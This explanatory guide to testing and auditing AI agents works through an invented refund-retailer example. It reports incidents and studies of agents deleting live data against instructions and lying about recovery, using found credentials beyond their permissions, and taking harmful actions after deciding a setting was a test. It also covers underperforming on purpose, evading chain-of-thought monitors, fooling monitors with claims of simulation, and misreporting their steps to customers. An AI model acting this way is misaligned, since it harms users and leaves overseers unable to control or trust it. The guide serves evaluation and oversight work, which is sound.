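Customers of AI companies have had similar accidents, usually because their test and live systems shared something. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. The agent was doing its development work on the same database that held his live records. Although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes, it deleted the database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

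PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a separate test environment. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was doing a routine job in that environment in April 2026 when its credentials failed. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data and its most recent backups. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed almost any other action. The provider later recovered the data.

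Lemkin and Crane both described their incidents publicly, and neither had much reason to play down the AI's part. Their systems' failure to keep testing separate from live operation is less open to dispute. Replit's agent had one database for both, and PocketOS had left a live key where a test agent could read it. The developer whose test copy contained links to his live files had made the same kind of mistake.

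### Simulated customers are too easy

Tests in a perfectly sealed sandbox can still mispredict how a workflow will perform. Researchers have recently compared simulated customers, like those in *τ-bench*, with people.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Xuhui Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer across the benchmark's 165 retail and airline tasks, then gave the same role to 31 AI models. The models were more cooperative than the people, wrote in a more uniform style, and seldom sounded frustrated or vague. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones. The simulated customers also rated the service more favourably. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic customers.

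Simulated customers can make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to carry out *τ-bench* retail tasks. Compared with these people, simulated customers made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Switching the model used to simulate the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

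For the refund retailer, a nine-point error would mean 900 decisions and $45,000 a month, more than the $25,000 that an agent with 95% accuracy would lose. The retailer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from its test score, because the error changes direction with the difficulty of the task and varies with the customer. It could ask a few dozen employees or customers to play some of the same cases and check where their results differ from the simulation's. Some gap would remain, because people in a study follow a script with no money of their own at stake, and they have less reason to argue, give up or lie than someone who wants a refund.

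### Models that recognise a test

The agent may also behave differently in a test if something in the sandbox shows that it isn't real. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem planted. A new model may therefore recognize a sandbox that the old one didn't, so a retailer that changes its model may need to improve the sandbox as well as rerun the tests.

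A model might behave better when it knows it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could instead deliberately underperform, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

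OpenAI, however, found a difference in the opposite direction. Models that often reason about how someone will grade them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This seems to depend partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that treats a warning as part of a puzzle may try to get around it. OpenAI gives no figures for the gap, but reports that models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production. A sandbox may therefore be fairly reliable for judging which of two models is safer, but not for estimating how safe either one is.

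In Anthropic's simulated version of its hacking incidents, an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. In a set of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time. In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, it had first concluded that some or all of the situation was fake.

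The models were right that they were in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that some of the simulated humans revealed this because their messages, which an AI had written, read like AI writing. The rates may therefore overstate what these models would do to systems they believed were real. But in the original incidents, Mythos 5 had described the real internet as a simulation and acted as if it were one. A model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real isn't safe if it often mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

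An example from Mythos 5's training is closer to a retailer's work. The model needed to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's payment card. It noted that using the card without permission might be financial misuse, then used it on the grounds that this was only a sandbox. If the refund agent pays the wrong card in a test, it may likewise have detected that the payment service was fake. The retailer should still count the run as a failure, because the agent might not recognise the real service as real.

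Some signs of a test are easy to remove, such as customers named "Test User 4", orders that all cost $100 and delivery dates in the future. Real requests with the personal details masked are harder to tell from live work. OpenAI has several models continue past conversations, with another model imitating the tools' replies, and compares the results. It warns that inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the test.

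The retailer can also search the traces for runs where the agent remarks that the case looks like a test, and report those runs separately. If the agent approves 4% of invalid claims overall but 15% of them when it mentions a test, the overall figure isn't a reliable forecast of its error rate after deployment. Finding few such remarks is little evidence that the agent didn't recognise the tests, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Shadow mode, in which the agent works on live requests without its decisions taking effect, removes many of the clues that a case is a test.

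Even realistic sandbox tests can miss problems that arise in situations nobody thought to test. Anthropic ran many hacking exercises before releasing its models, but none combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The models faced roughly that combination in the incidents.

### Checking the sandbox itself

Before each batch of tests, the retailer should check that the sandbox is sealed. Anthropic now asks the outside organisations that run its riskiest tests to do this before every evaluation. A simple way to check is to log in to the sandbox with the agent's account and use each of the agent's tools to try to reach the live order database, the live payment service and a harmless web page that the retailer owns. Every attempt should fail. If a supplier runs the sandbox, the retailer should still run the check itself, since Anthropic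 could not tell from its agreement with a supplier that the machines were online.

The agent needs test-only credentials, but PocketOS shows why they aren't enough. Someone also has to search everything the agent can read, including old scripts and shared folders, for live keys. Each live key should permit only the job it was made for. Backups should be kept under a separate account so that no single key can delete both the data and the backup.

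The practice form suggests that if a stand-in breaks unexpectedly, the software should end the run, mark the result as void and alert someone. Otherwise the agent may look for the real thing. For the same reason, Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that each task can be solved. The agent also needs a working way to give up. In the January incident, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime entered somebody else's system.

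This rule conflicts with fault injection, which requires the agent to continue after a tool breaks. The retailer can use both by labelling the deliberate faults in advance and, after confirming that the sandbox is sealed, letting only the runs with those faults continue.

Anthropic now recommends telling the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the first wording still applies, but the second is false and may persuade the agent that whatever it finds is part of the test. However, an instruction used only in the sandbox makes the tested workflow different from the live one. The retailer would do better with a rule it can keep after release, such as "Use only the tools provided, and pass the case to staff if one of them fails."

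### Watching tests as they run

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a person watching a screen to stop it. Nobody will watch all 2,400 runs in the refund agent's test plan either, let alone runs as long as the Anthropic ones that went wrong, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. The software therefore has to block a forbidden action before it happens, then call a person.

For most organisations, the best alarm is a simple rule: the sandbox ends the run if the agent tries to contact any system outside a short approved list. This requires no AI and no judgement about what the agent intended. Anthropic has added an AI classifier that looks for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a member of staff. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, which is reassuring, although it built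 them after it knew what to look for.

An alarm that relies on an AI model can also be misled by the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the trace of the harmful software package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when it was given only the actions and their results, without the agent's reasoning. The retailer's alarm should likewise check what the agent tried to do, such as paying a card that isn't on the order, before considering the agent's explanation.

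### What cutting off the internet costs

In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that the company moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. Developers normally run public tests of web search on the live internet, so Anthropic lost some of its ability to measure how well its models search the web.

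The refund retailer gives up much less, because its orders, policy and payment records are its own and it can copy or imitate them all. The main exception might be the delivery company's tracking page. The retailer could save a few hundred of these pages, including ones with lost parcels and error messages, and serve them from inside the sandbox. The dates on the copies need to match the dummy orders. Otherwise the agent may fail a case for the wrong reason or realise that the parcel doesn't exist.

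An agent that researches suppliers or checks competitors' prices probably needs some testing on the live internet. Saved pages would show whether it can read, but not whether it can search, cope with a changed website or notice that a page is out of date. In live tests, the agent should have no passwords or payment details, no ability to submit forms, and an alarm that can stop it. The first batches should be small enough for someone to read every trace. Limits on the browsing tool aren't enough by themselves, since several Claude models found ways round the limits on theirs.

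Realistic records need care even in a sealed sandbox. If the dummy orders contain customers' real email addresses and the fake email service fails, the agent may tell several hundred people that their refunds are on the way. The retailer can replace each address with a plausible one on a domain it owns. The records stay almost as realistic, and any stray message goes to the retailer.

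## Auditing the logs and the logic

After the sandbox tests, the refund retailer has 2,400 traces to audit. The final records show only whether each result is right, so the retailer also needs to check whether the agent was allowed to reach it that way and whether the same reasoning would work for other customers.

### What a trace must hold

Huo and colleagues say each step of a trace should record the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and the result. These records are enough to follow the agent's work, but not to judge whether the agent was allowed to do it.

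| Contents | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, refund policy and tools | Whether the fault is in the current workflow or one the retailer has already replaced |
| Inputs, including any documents the agent opened | Whether the agent had the facts it needed |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and full result | Whether a payment went through, and to which card |
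| Each permission check and its result | Whether the software would have blocked a forbidden action |
| Each approval: who gave it, when, and on what terms | Whether the approval covers the action that followed |
| Each change to a record, with the values before and after | Whether a balance fell below its limit and then recovered |

Approvals need the most detail in the log. If a manager approves a refund of $140 and the agent pays $160, an auditor can't see the discrepancy from an entry that records only "approved". In the payment tests that Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built for *BizAgentBench*, each approval covers one request on its current terms, and any change in the terms requires a new approval. The trace should also keep attempts that the software rejected, because they show what the agent would have done with looser permissions.

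The software that runs the tools should write the trace, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, in which any later edit is detectable, with personal details removed where necessary. But if the retailer blanks out every card number, nobody can check that the money went back to the original card, so it should replace each number with a code that stays the same wherever that card appears. Huo and colleagues advise keeping traces at least until the rollout is complete, although the law may require longer.

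### A right answer reached by breaking a rule

In this invented example, the retailer's policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. The agent must confirm the customer's identity before paying, refund the original card, and get staff approval for refunds above $100. The request arrives on 20 March.

| Line | What the trace records | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer writes that the kettle in order 5512 arrived chipped, and asks for $84 back. | No fault. The message doesn't prove who sent it. |
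| 2 | The agent looks up the order: one kettle, $84, ordered 1 March, delivered 6 March, card ending 4410. | Permitted. The agent now has both dates. |
| 3 | The agent's stated reasoning is that the order is 19 days old, so a refund is due. | Right conclusion, wrong calculation. The policy counts from delivery, 14 days ago. |
| 4 | The agent pays $84 to card 4410. The permission check finds the amount under $100, and the payment succeeds. | Right amount, right card, no approval needed. But the agent has not confirmed the customer's identity, so this breaks the policy. |
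| 5 | The agent emails a code to the account holder. The customer enters it correctly. | Too late. A failed check could not have stopped the payment. |
| 6 | The order changes from "delivered" to "refunded". No other record changes. | Matches the expected final records. |
| 7 | The agent tells the customer that it confirmed their identity and then paid the refund. | False. It paid first. |

The output is right, so a test that compares only the final records would pass this run. But the agent paid someone it had not identified, which was not permitted. An impostor who knew the order number could have triggered the same payment, although the money would still have gone to the real customer's card.

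The logic would also fail in other cases, such as when a customer writes 33 days after ordering and 28 days after delivery. The policy entitles this customer to a refund, but an agent that counts from the order date will refuse it. The auditor can confirm the fault by changing the dates in the dummy order and rerunning the case. This rerun matters because line 3 contains only what the model wrote about its decision, and the model may have decided on some other basis.

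The two faults probably need different repairs. The retailer can fix the identity problem with code that blocks the payment tool until the identity check has passed. For the date problem, the auditor should first read the prompt. If it allows refunds "within 30 days of the order", the model followed the prompt and the person who wrote it made the mistake.

Reading a long prompt for mistakes like this is tedious, and people tend to skim. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes experts who received an AI-written account of how an old program worked. It was over 2,500 words long, and they glanced at the first lines and replied that it looked good. The article recommends giving the expert a list of the individual rules and asking them to confirm or correct each one. The retailer's returns manager would probably spot "the 30 days start on the order date" in seconds if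 it were on its own line.

An AI model can draft the list. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) had a model extract checkable rules from the prompts of customer-service agents. They checked ten of the rules by hand and found that nine were faithful to the prompt and one had lost a condition. That kind of error is easy to miss, because a rule such as "refund damaged goods within 30 days" still looks complete without the time limit.

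### How often success hides a broken procedure

Several research teams have counted runs that break a rule but still end correctly, as the kettle refund did. The share they found ranges from none to more than four in five.

| Study | Runs with the right result | Share that broke a rule | Rules counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 58 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | Any rule in the agent's instructions, including style |
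| Cao and colleagues | Airline and retail runs by three models | 27–78%, depending on the model and task | Company policy, accuracy of statements, and the customer's wishes and questions |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 921 by 14 models | 28% | Permission, evidence and prohibited actions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 97 by GPT-6 Sol | 5% | Approvals, limits and protected records |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32 by Claude Opus 5 | 0% | The same |

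The most common violation that Sharma and colleagues found was also the least alarming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same step 449 times, which its instructions forbade but the customer would seldom notice. Other violations were more serious. o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times, while the other two models never did. All three had similar success rates, so a retailer comparing them by success rate alone would have missed this difference.

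Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call these runs "corrupt successes". They graded runs on the *τ-bench* retail and airline tasks for both what the agent did and what it told the customer. GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of retail runs, but only 58% when success also required following the rules. The stricter measure also changed the ranking of models, as Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on results alone but trailed it by 16% to 27% when the rules counted. A model did most of the grading, and all three agents date from 2025.

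The two newest studies use programs to grade every run and cover more recent models. For *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) turned 47 real cases of people seeking medical care into simulations in which an agent must deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Of the 254 runs that reached the right outcome improperly, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 acted or made a statement without evidence, and 88 did something prohibited, with some runs in more than one group. Most of the missing permissions concerned the patient's consent. When the researchers gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that both succeeded and obeyed the rules rose from 30% to 91% in one model and from 44% to 97% in the other. This suggests that many violations occur because agents improvise a procedure, and that writing the procedure out may prevent a good share of them.

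*BizAgentBench* is closer to the retailer's work. Zhao and colleagues based its 50 tasks on procedures at a large payments company and included 789 documents, some out of date, and 601 business tools. A run has to reach the goal, follow the required process, and leave protected records alone. Claude Opus 5 reached the goal in 64.0% of its runs and met all three requirements in the same 64.0%. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal in 64.7% and met all three requirements in 61.3%. For the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 42.0% and 32.7%.

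One task shows why the trace should record the balance after every change. A customer's account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The agent immediately pays a $60 bill, emptying the account. After a refund and a correction, the agent pays the second bill, and the account ends at $28.66. Every final check passes, but the agent has broken the customer's $20 minimum. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached its goal this way in four runs.

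Claude Opus 5 appears in both of these studies. In the payment tasks, its score did not drop when the process was also counted, though that result rests on only 32 successes, with one run per task. In the patient cases, it reached the right outcome in 81.6% of runs, but only 52.5% also followed the rules. The gap between the studies is still too wide to be mainly luck. A more likely explanation is that the patient cases contain more points where an agent needs someone's consent. The retailer cannot use a published rate to determine how often its own agent breaks its own rules.

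### Finding failures in thousands of traces

The retailer's staff won't read all 2,400 traces closely, but someone has to read a sample before they can automate the review of the rest. The sample should contain one randomly chosen run from each of 150 cases, because repeated runs of a case often fail in the same way.

For each trace, the reader writes a plain sentence about the first thing that went wrong. After a few dozen traces, similar notes start to form groups, and the readers name each group and count its notes. Starting from a published list of failure types is quicker. Huo and colleagues cite one with 14 types, drawn from more than 1,600 traces of agents working in teams. But the retailer would never learn from a general category such as poor coordination that its agent counts from the wrong date.

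The counts in this table are illustrative.

| Failure type | Traces out of 150 | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a search that already worked | 21 | Count identical tool calls in each run |
| Counts the 30 days from the order date | 9 | Requests made 28 days after delivery and 33 after the order |
| Tells the customer about a rule that doesn't exist | 6 | Compare each rule in the message with the policy |
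| Pays before checking identity | 4 | Search every trace for a payment with no earlier identity check |

Repeated searches are the most common failure here but the least important. They take time and money, though some may be sensible double-checking. In *BizAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made an average of 191 tool calls per task, 16 of which exactly repeated an earlier database read, compared with 112 calls in the reference solutions. The retailer should fix the identity problem first, although it is the rarest of the four.

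Once a failure has a name, the retailer can usually write a test for it and run that test on all 2,400 traces and every later version of the agent. Huo and colleagues observe that developers inspect traces while debugging but seldom turn what they find into automatic checks, partly because the software for viewing traces is separate from the software for running tests.

A random sample also gives a fair estimate of how common each failure is, but it will miss rare ones. The retailer should therefore also read suspicious traces, such as the longest runs, those with tool errors, and those with the largest payments. It should leave these out of the estimate, because they would make failures look more common than they are.

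Automated checking is cheap enough to run on every trace. Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to compare each run with the extracted rules, at about two cents per trace. At that rate, checking the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests would cost about $190. The staff time spent on alerts costs more. One mistake can break two overlapping rules and trigger two alerts, so the retailer should count affected traces rather than alerts.

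### Locating the faulty step

When a long run fails, the auditor has to find the step where it went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a system for automating this search, defines the critical error as the one without which the run could have succeeded. If the agent misreads a date at step 3 and sends a refusal at step 12 as a result, the critical error is at step 3.

Current models are poor at finding the faulty step in a failed transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on this task. The top scores were 52% on short transcripts, which averaged 9 steps, and 39% on long ones, which averaged 29. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and 36%. The scores on long transcripts are rough, because they are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that there were only 28 of these transcripts. The models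 were better at the easier task of identifying which agent in a team was responsible, and Opus 5 did so correctly in 82% of the long transcripts.

Reorganising the trace before the model reads it seems to help. The method in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) first converts the trace into a structured graph of steps. With two older models, it found the faulty step in 28–31% of cases, compared with 2–4% when the same models read the raw trace, but it still picked the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time. It also named the right type of failure in 42–46% of cases, up from 18–21%.

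Some of the remaining error may come from asking for a single faulty step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that several steps can cause a failure together, in which case no single step is the right answer. People also disagree when labeling long traces, so the labels used to score the models are uncertain.

The retailer can use an automatic answer to suggest where to start reading. To confirm it, the auditor corrects the suspected step and restarts the run from there several times. If most of the restarted runs succeed, that step probably caused the failure. But this approach starts with a run already known to have failed. The kettle refund passed its final check, so nobody would have sent it for diagnosis.

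### Setting up a model judge

Programs can check amounts, dates and the order of steps, but they can't easily check whether the agent described the refund policy correctly, because a correct description can be worded in many ways. For questions like this, the retailer can use a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's work.

A judge works best with a narrow question. Sharma and colleagues use a separate judge for each kind of rule, and give it a scoring guide and only the relevant part of the trace. The judge draws up a checklist from the rules, looks for evidence in the trace, and counts the violations. The retailer's judge might receive the refund policy and the agent's final message, with instructions to mark the message pass or fail and quote any sentence that misstates the policy. The quotation lets a person check the verdict quickly. For questions about actions, the judge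 should not see the agent's reasoning, because reasoning of this kind misled Anthropic's monitor.

A program should check the judge's verdict wherever it can. Rao (2025), in *AI in the Pipeline*, describes an AI reviewer that told programmers to delete a line of code as unused when the next lines used it. He began passing such comments to an ordinary code checker and marked any it couldn't confirm as advice only before sending them out. The retailer can do the same when a judge reports that the agent paid the wrong amount, by having a program check the payment ledger.

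Before relying on a judge, the retailer has to compare it with people. Two employees label a set of traces without seeing the judge's verdicts, and discuss the ones where they differ. The retailer uses some of these traces to improve the judge's instructions and keeps the rest to measure its accuracy. (The employees will make mistakes too, which limits how precise the measurement can be.)

Published checks of judges often measure only false alarms. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as their judge, and human reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 violations it had reported, or 89%. The reviewers also read all 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with about 94–95% of those labels. In some of the other runs, the judge had flagged harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" in place of "non-refundable". These are good results, but both checks covered only what the judge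 had flagged, so they can't show how many violations it missed.

The same gap makes it hard to rule out favouritism. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents under test, so it graded its own work. People confirmed its verdicts about equally often for all three agents, which is mildly reassuring, but any leniency would show up in the violations it failed to flag.

A judge can miss many failures even when the violations it reports are real. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a person checked 13 violations that one judge had reported and found that all 13 were real. But when the researchers used that judge's scores to identify runs that had failed the task, it caught only 48% of them at the reported threshold. This was difficult because the judge was scoring conduct and had no access to the correct final records.

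*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that judges can also be unreliable on long traces. *Diagnosing with Insights* finds that judges mix up steps and that where something appears in the trace influences their judgments. Giving the judge only a few relevant steps avoids some of these problems.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge with known error rates can still give a useful estimate of how often the agent fails. Suppose the retailer's employees have labelled 100 traces as faulty and 200 as sound. The judge flags 80 of the faulty traces, so its detection rate is 80%. It also flags 10 of the sound ones, so its false-alarm rate is 5%.

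The retailer then runs the judge on all 2,400 traces, and it flags 264 of them, or 11%. Some of these are false alarms, and the judge has also missed some real faults. If f is the true failure rate, the flagged share should be

flagged share = detection rate × f + false-alarm rate × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

f = (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.08

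The estimated failure rate is therefore 8%, not 11%. That means about 192 faulty runs, of which the judge flagged about 154 and missed about 38. The other 110 flagged runs were sound, so someone who reads every flagged trace will find nothing wrong in about four out of ten.

With a weaker judge, the correction would raise the estimate instead of lowering it. If the detection rate were 48% and the false-alarm rate still 5%, the same 11% would mean that about 14% of runs were faulty.

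The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 8% could easily produce ten false alarms in 200 sound traces. At 3%, the failure rate would be about 10%, and at 8%, about 4%. When failures are rare, most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so the retailer can reduce it more by labelling extra sound traces than by running the judge on more cases. If the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, and the retailer can conclude only that failures are too rare for this judge to measure.

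The faulty traces should not come from the judge's own flags, or its detection rate will look close to 100%. At a failure rate of 8%, the retailer would have to read about 1,250 randomly chosen traces to find 100 faulty ones. It is faster to make some, for instance by moving the identity check in a sound trace to after the payment. Zhao and colleagues test their grading programs with deliberate violations of this kind. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the retailer should include as many natural ones as it can. It also has to measure the judge again whenever it changes the agent's model, because the new agent may fail in ways the judge is worse at detecting.

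### What the agent's own account leaves out

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought. This passage is more text that the model has produced, and it may leave out something the decision depended on, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached that decision.

The reasoning is still worth reading, because in the kettle trace it revealed a date error that nothing else in the run would have exposed. A bad reason in a trace is worth investigating, but a good one is only weak evidence that the agent acted on it. The retailer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the agent writes that it refused a refund because the item was used, but still refuses after the retailer changes the record to show the item unopened, the stated reason did not determine the decision.

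Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their chains of thought. The finding came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, but still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. According to Transformer, Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, and OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now."

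An agent's messages to customers can be just as unreliable. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would carry out an action they had confirmed, then never called the tool. An agent may also fail to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. The retailer can require its agent to list every tool that failed and every document it could not open. The retailer should then compare that list with the tool log, since the agent may omit obstacles from the list too.

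Careless work is harder to detect, because a single trace seldom shows whether the agent could have done better. The paired requests from the sandbox tests can help. If a polite customer and one who boasts about exploiting return policies make the same valid claim, the auditor can compare how thoroughly the agent investigated each request.

### Checking against independent records

An agent's statement that it did something should never be the only evidence that it did. The retailer needs to check important statements against a record that the agent cannot write or edit.

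| What the agent reports | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| It paid the refund | The payment provider's ledger, including the amount, card and number of payments |
| It confirmed the customer's identity | The identity service's log, with a time earlier than the payment |
| A manager approved the refund | The approval system, with the manager's name and the exact terms |
| It read the refund policy | The tool log, showing which file it opened and which version |
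| The order doesn't exist | A fresh search of the order database, plus the log of any failed searches |
| Nothing went wrong | The log of tool errors, rejected actions and repeated attempts |
| It changed nothing else | The database's own history of changes |

A program can make nearly all of these comparisons on every run, so the retailer doesn't need to sample them. The program should take the ledger entry directly from the payment provider, because the tool's reply in the trace may be out of date or wrong. Some statements can't be checked against any independent record, such as that the agent considered a customer's explanation fairly or tried as hard as it could. For these, the retailer has to rely on paired requests and on people reading the traces.

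## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The retailer plans to have staff approve every refund above $100. This protects its money only if staff reject invalid requests, and two habits make that less likely. Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, an employee approves a late claim because the AI agent recommended it, even though the delivery date is on the same screen. Habituation means approving by routine, so after several hundred valid requests, the same employee may stop looking at the delivery date.

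*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research that predates language models. The review suggests that language models may make the bias worse because their fluent prose can sound more certain than it should, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

### Errors planted in code

Researchers measure how well people review by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the supplied checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

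In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. But a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and the participant misread it in five of those. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not.

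Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier work scored. Practice may explain part of that gain. Success also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

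### Errors planted in medical advice

People trained to question AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations.

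After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the three cases with errors accounted for all of it, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. The trial measured the quality of their reasoning, not the number of errors they caught, so its result isn't comparable with the 39% for code.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even experts miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

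Time pressure seems to affect the size of mistakes more than their number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time, a wrong suggestion led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. This was no more frequent under a time limit, but the experts relied more on the AI and the resulting errors were larger. Most refund decisions are yes or no, so this finding may carry over only to partial refunds, where errors vary in size.

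*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that showing people an AI's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. Reviewers may therefore scrutinize a refund request less when the agent includes a persuasive explanation than when it gives only the facts.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists usually identified clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) from AMIE, a medical language model. They reported such hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, and many were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. Cardiologists working with the model also made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they failed to notice.

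### Approving an assistant's actions

Reviewing a refund is more like approving an action than diagnosing a patient. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

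Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only 12 let it read private messages. The retailer will face the same ambiguity when its agent offers an unhappy customer a $10 voucher that the policy doesn't mention. It needs to tell staff whether to judge by what the policy allows or by what seems reasonable.

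### What a 97% approval rate means

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber concluded from this figure that human approval had become a formality. Anthropic's later page, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%.

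Reviewers who approve nearly every request may be missing errors, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If 97% of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Suppose an AI refund agent sends staff 1,000 requests a month, 30 of them wrong. A careful employee might refuse 27 of the wrong requests and three sound ones by mistake, while another might refuse 30 at random. Both would have a 97% approval rate. Planting 50 extra errors would tell them apart, because the careful employee would refuse far more of them.

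| | Careful employee | Employee who refuses 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests approved | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Wrong refunds stopped | 27 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| Planted errors caught | About 45 of 50 | 1 or 2 of 50 |

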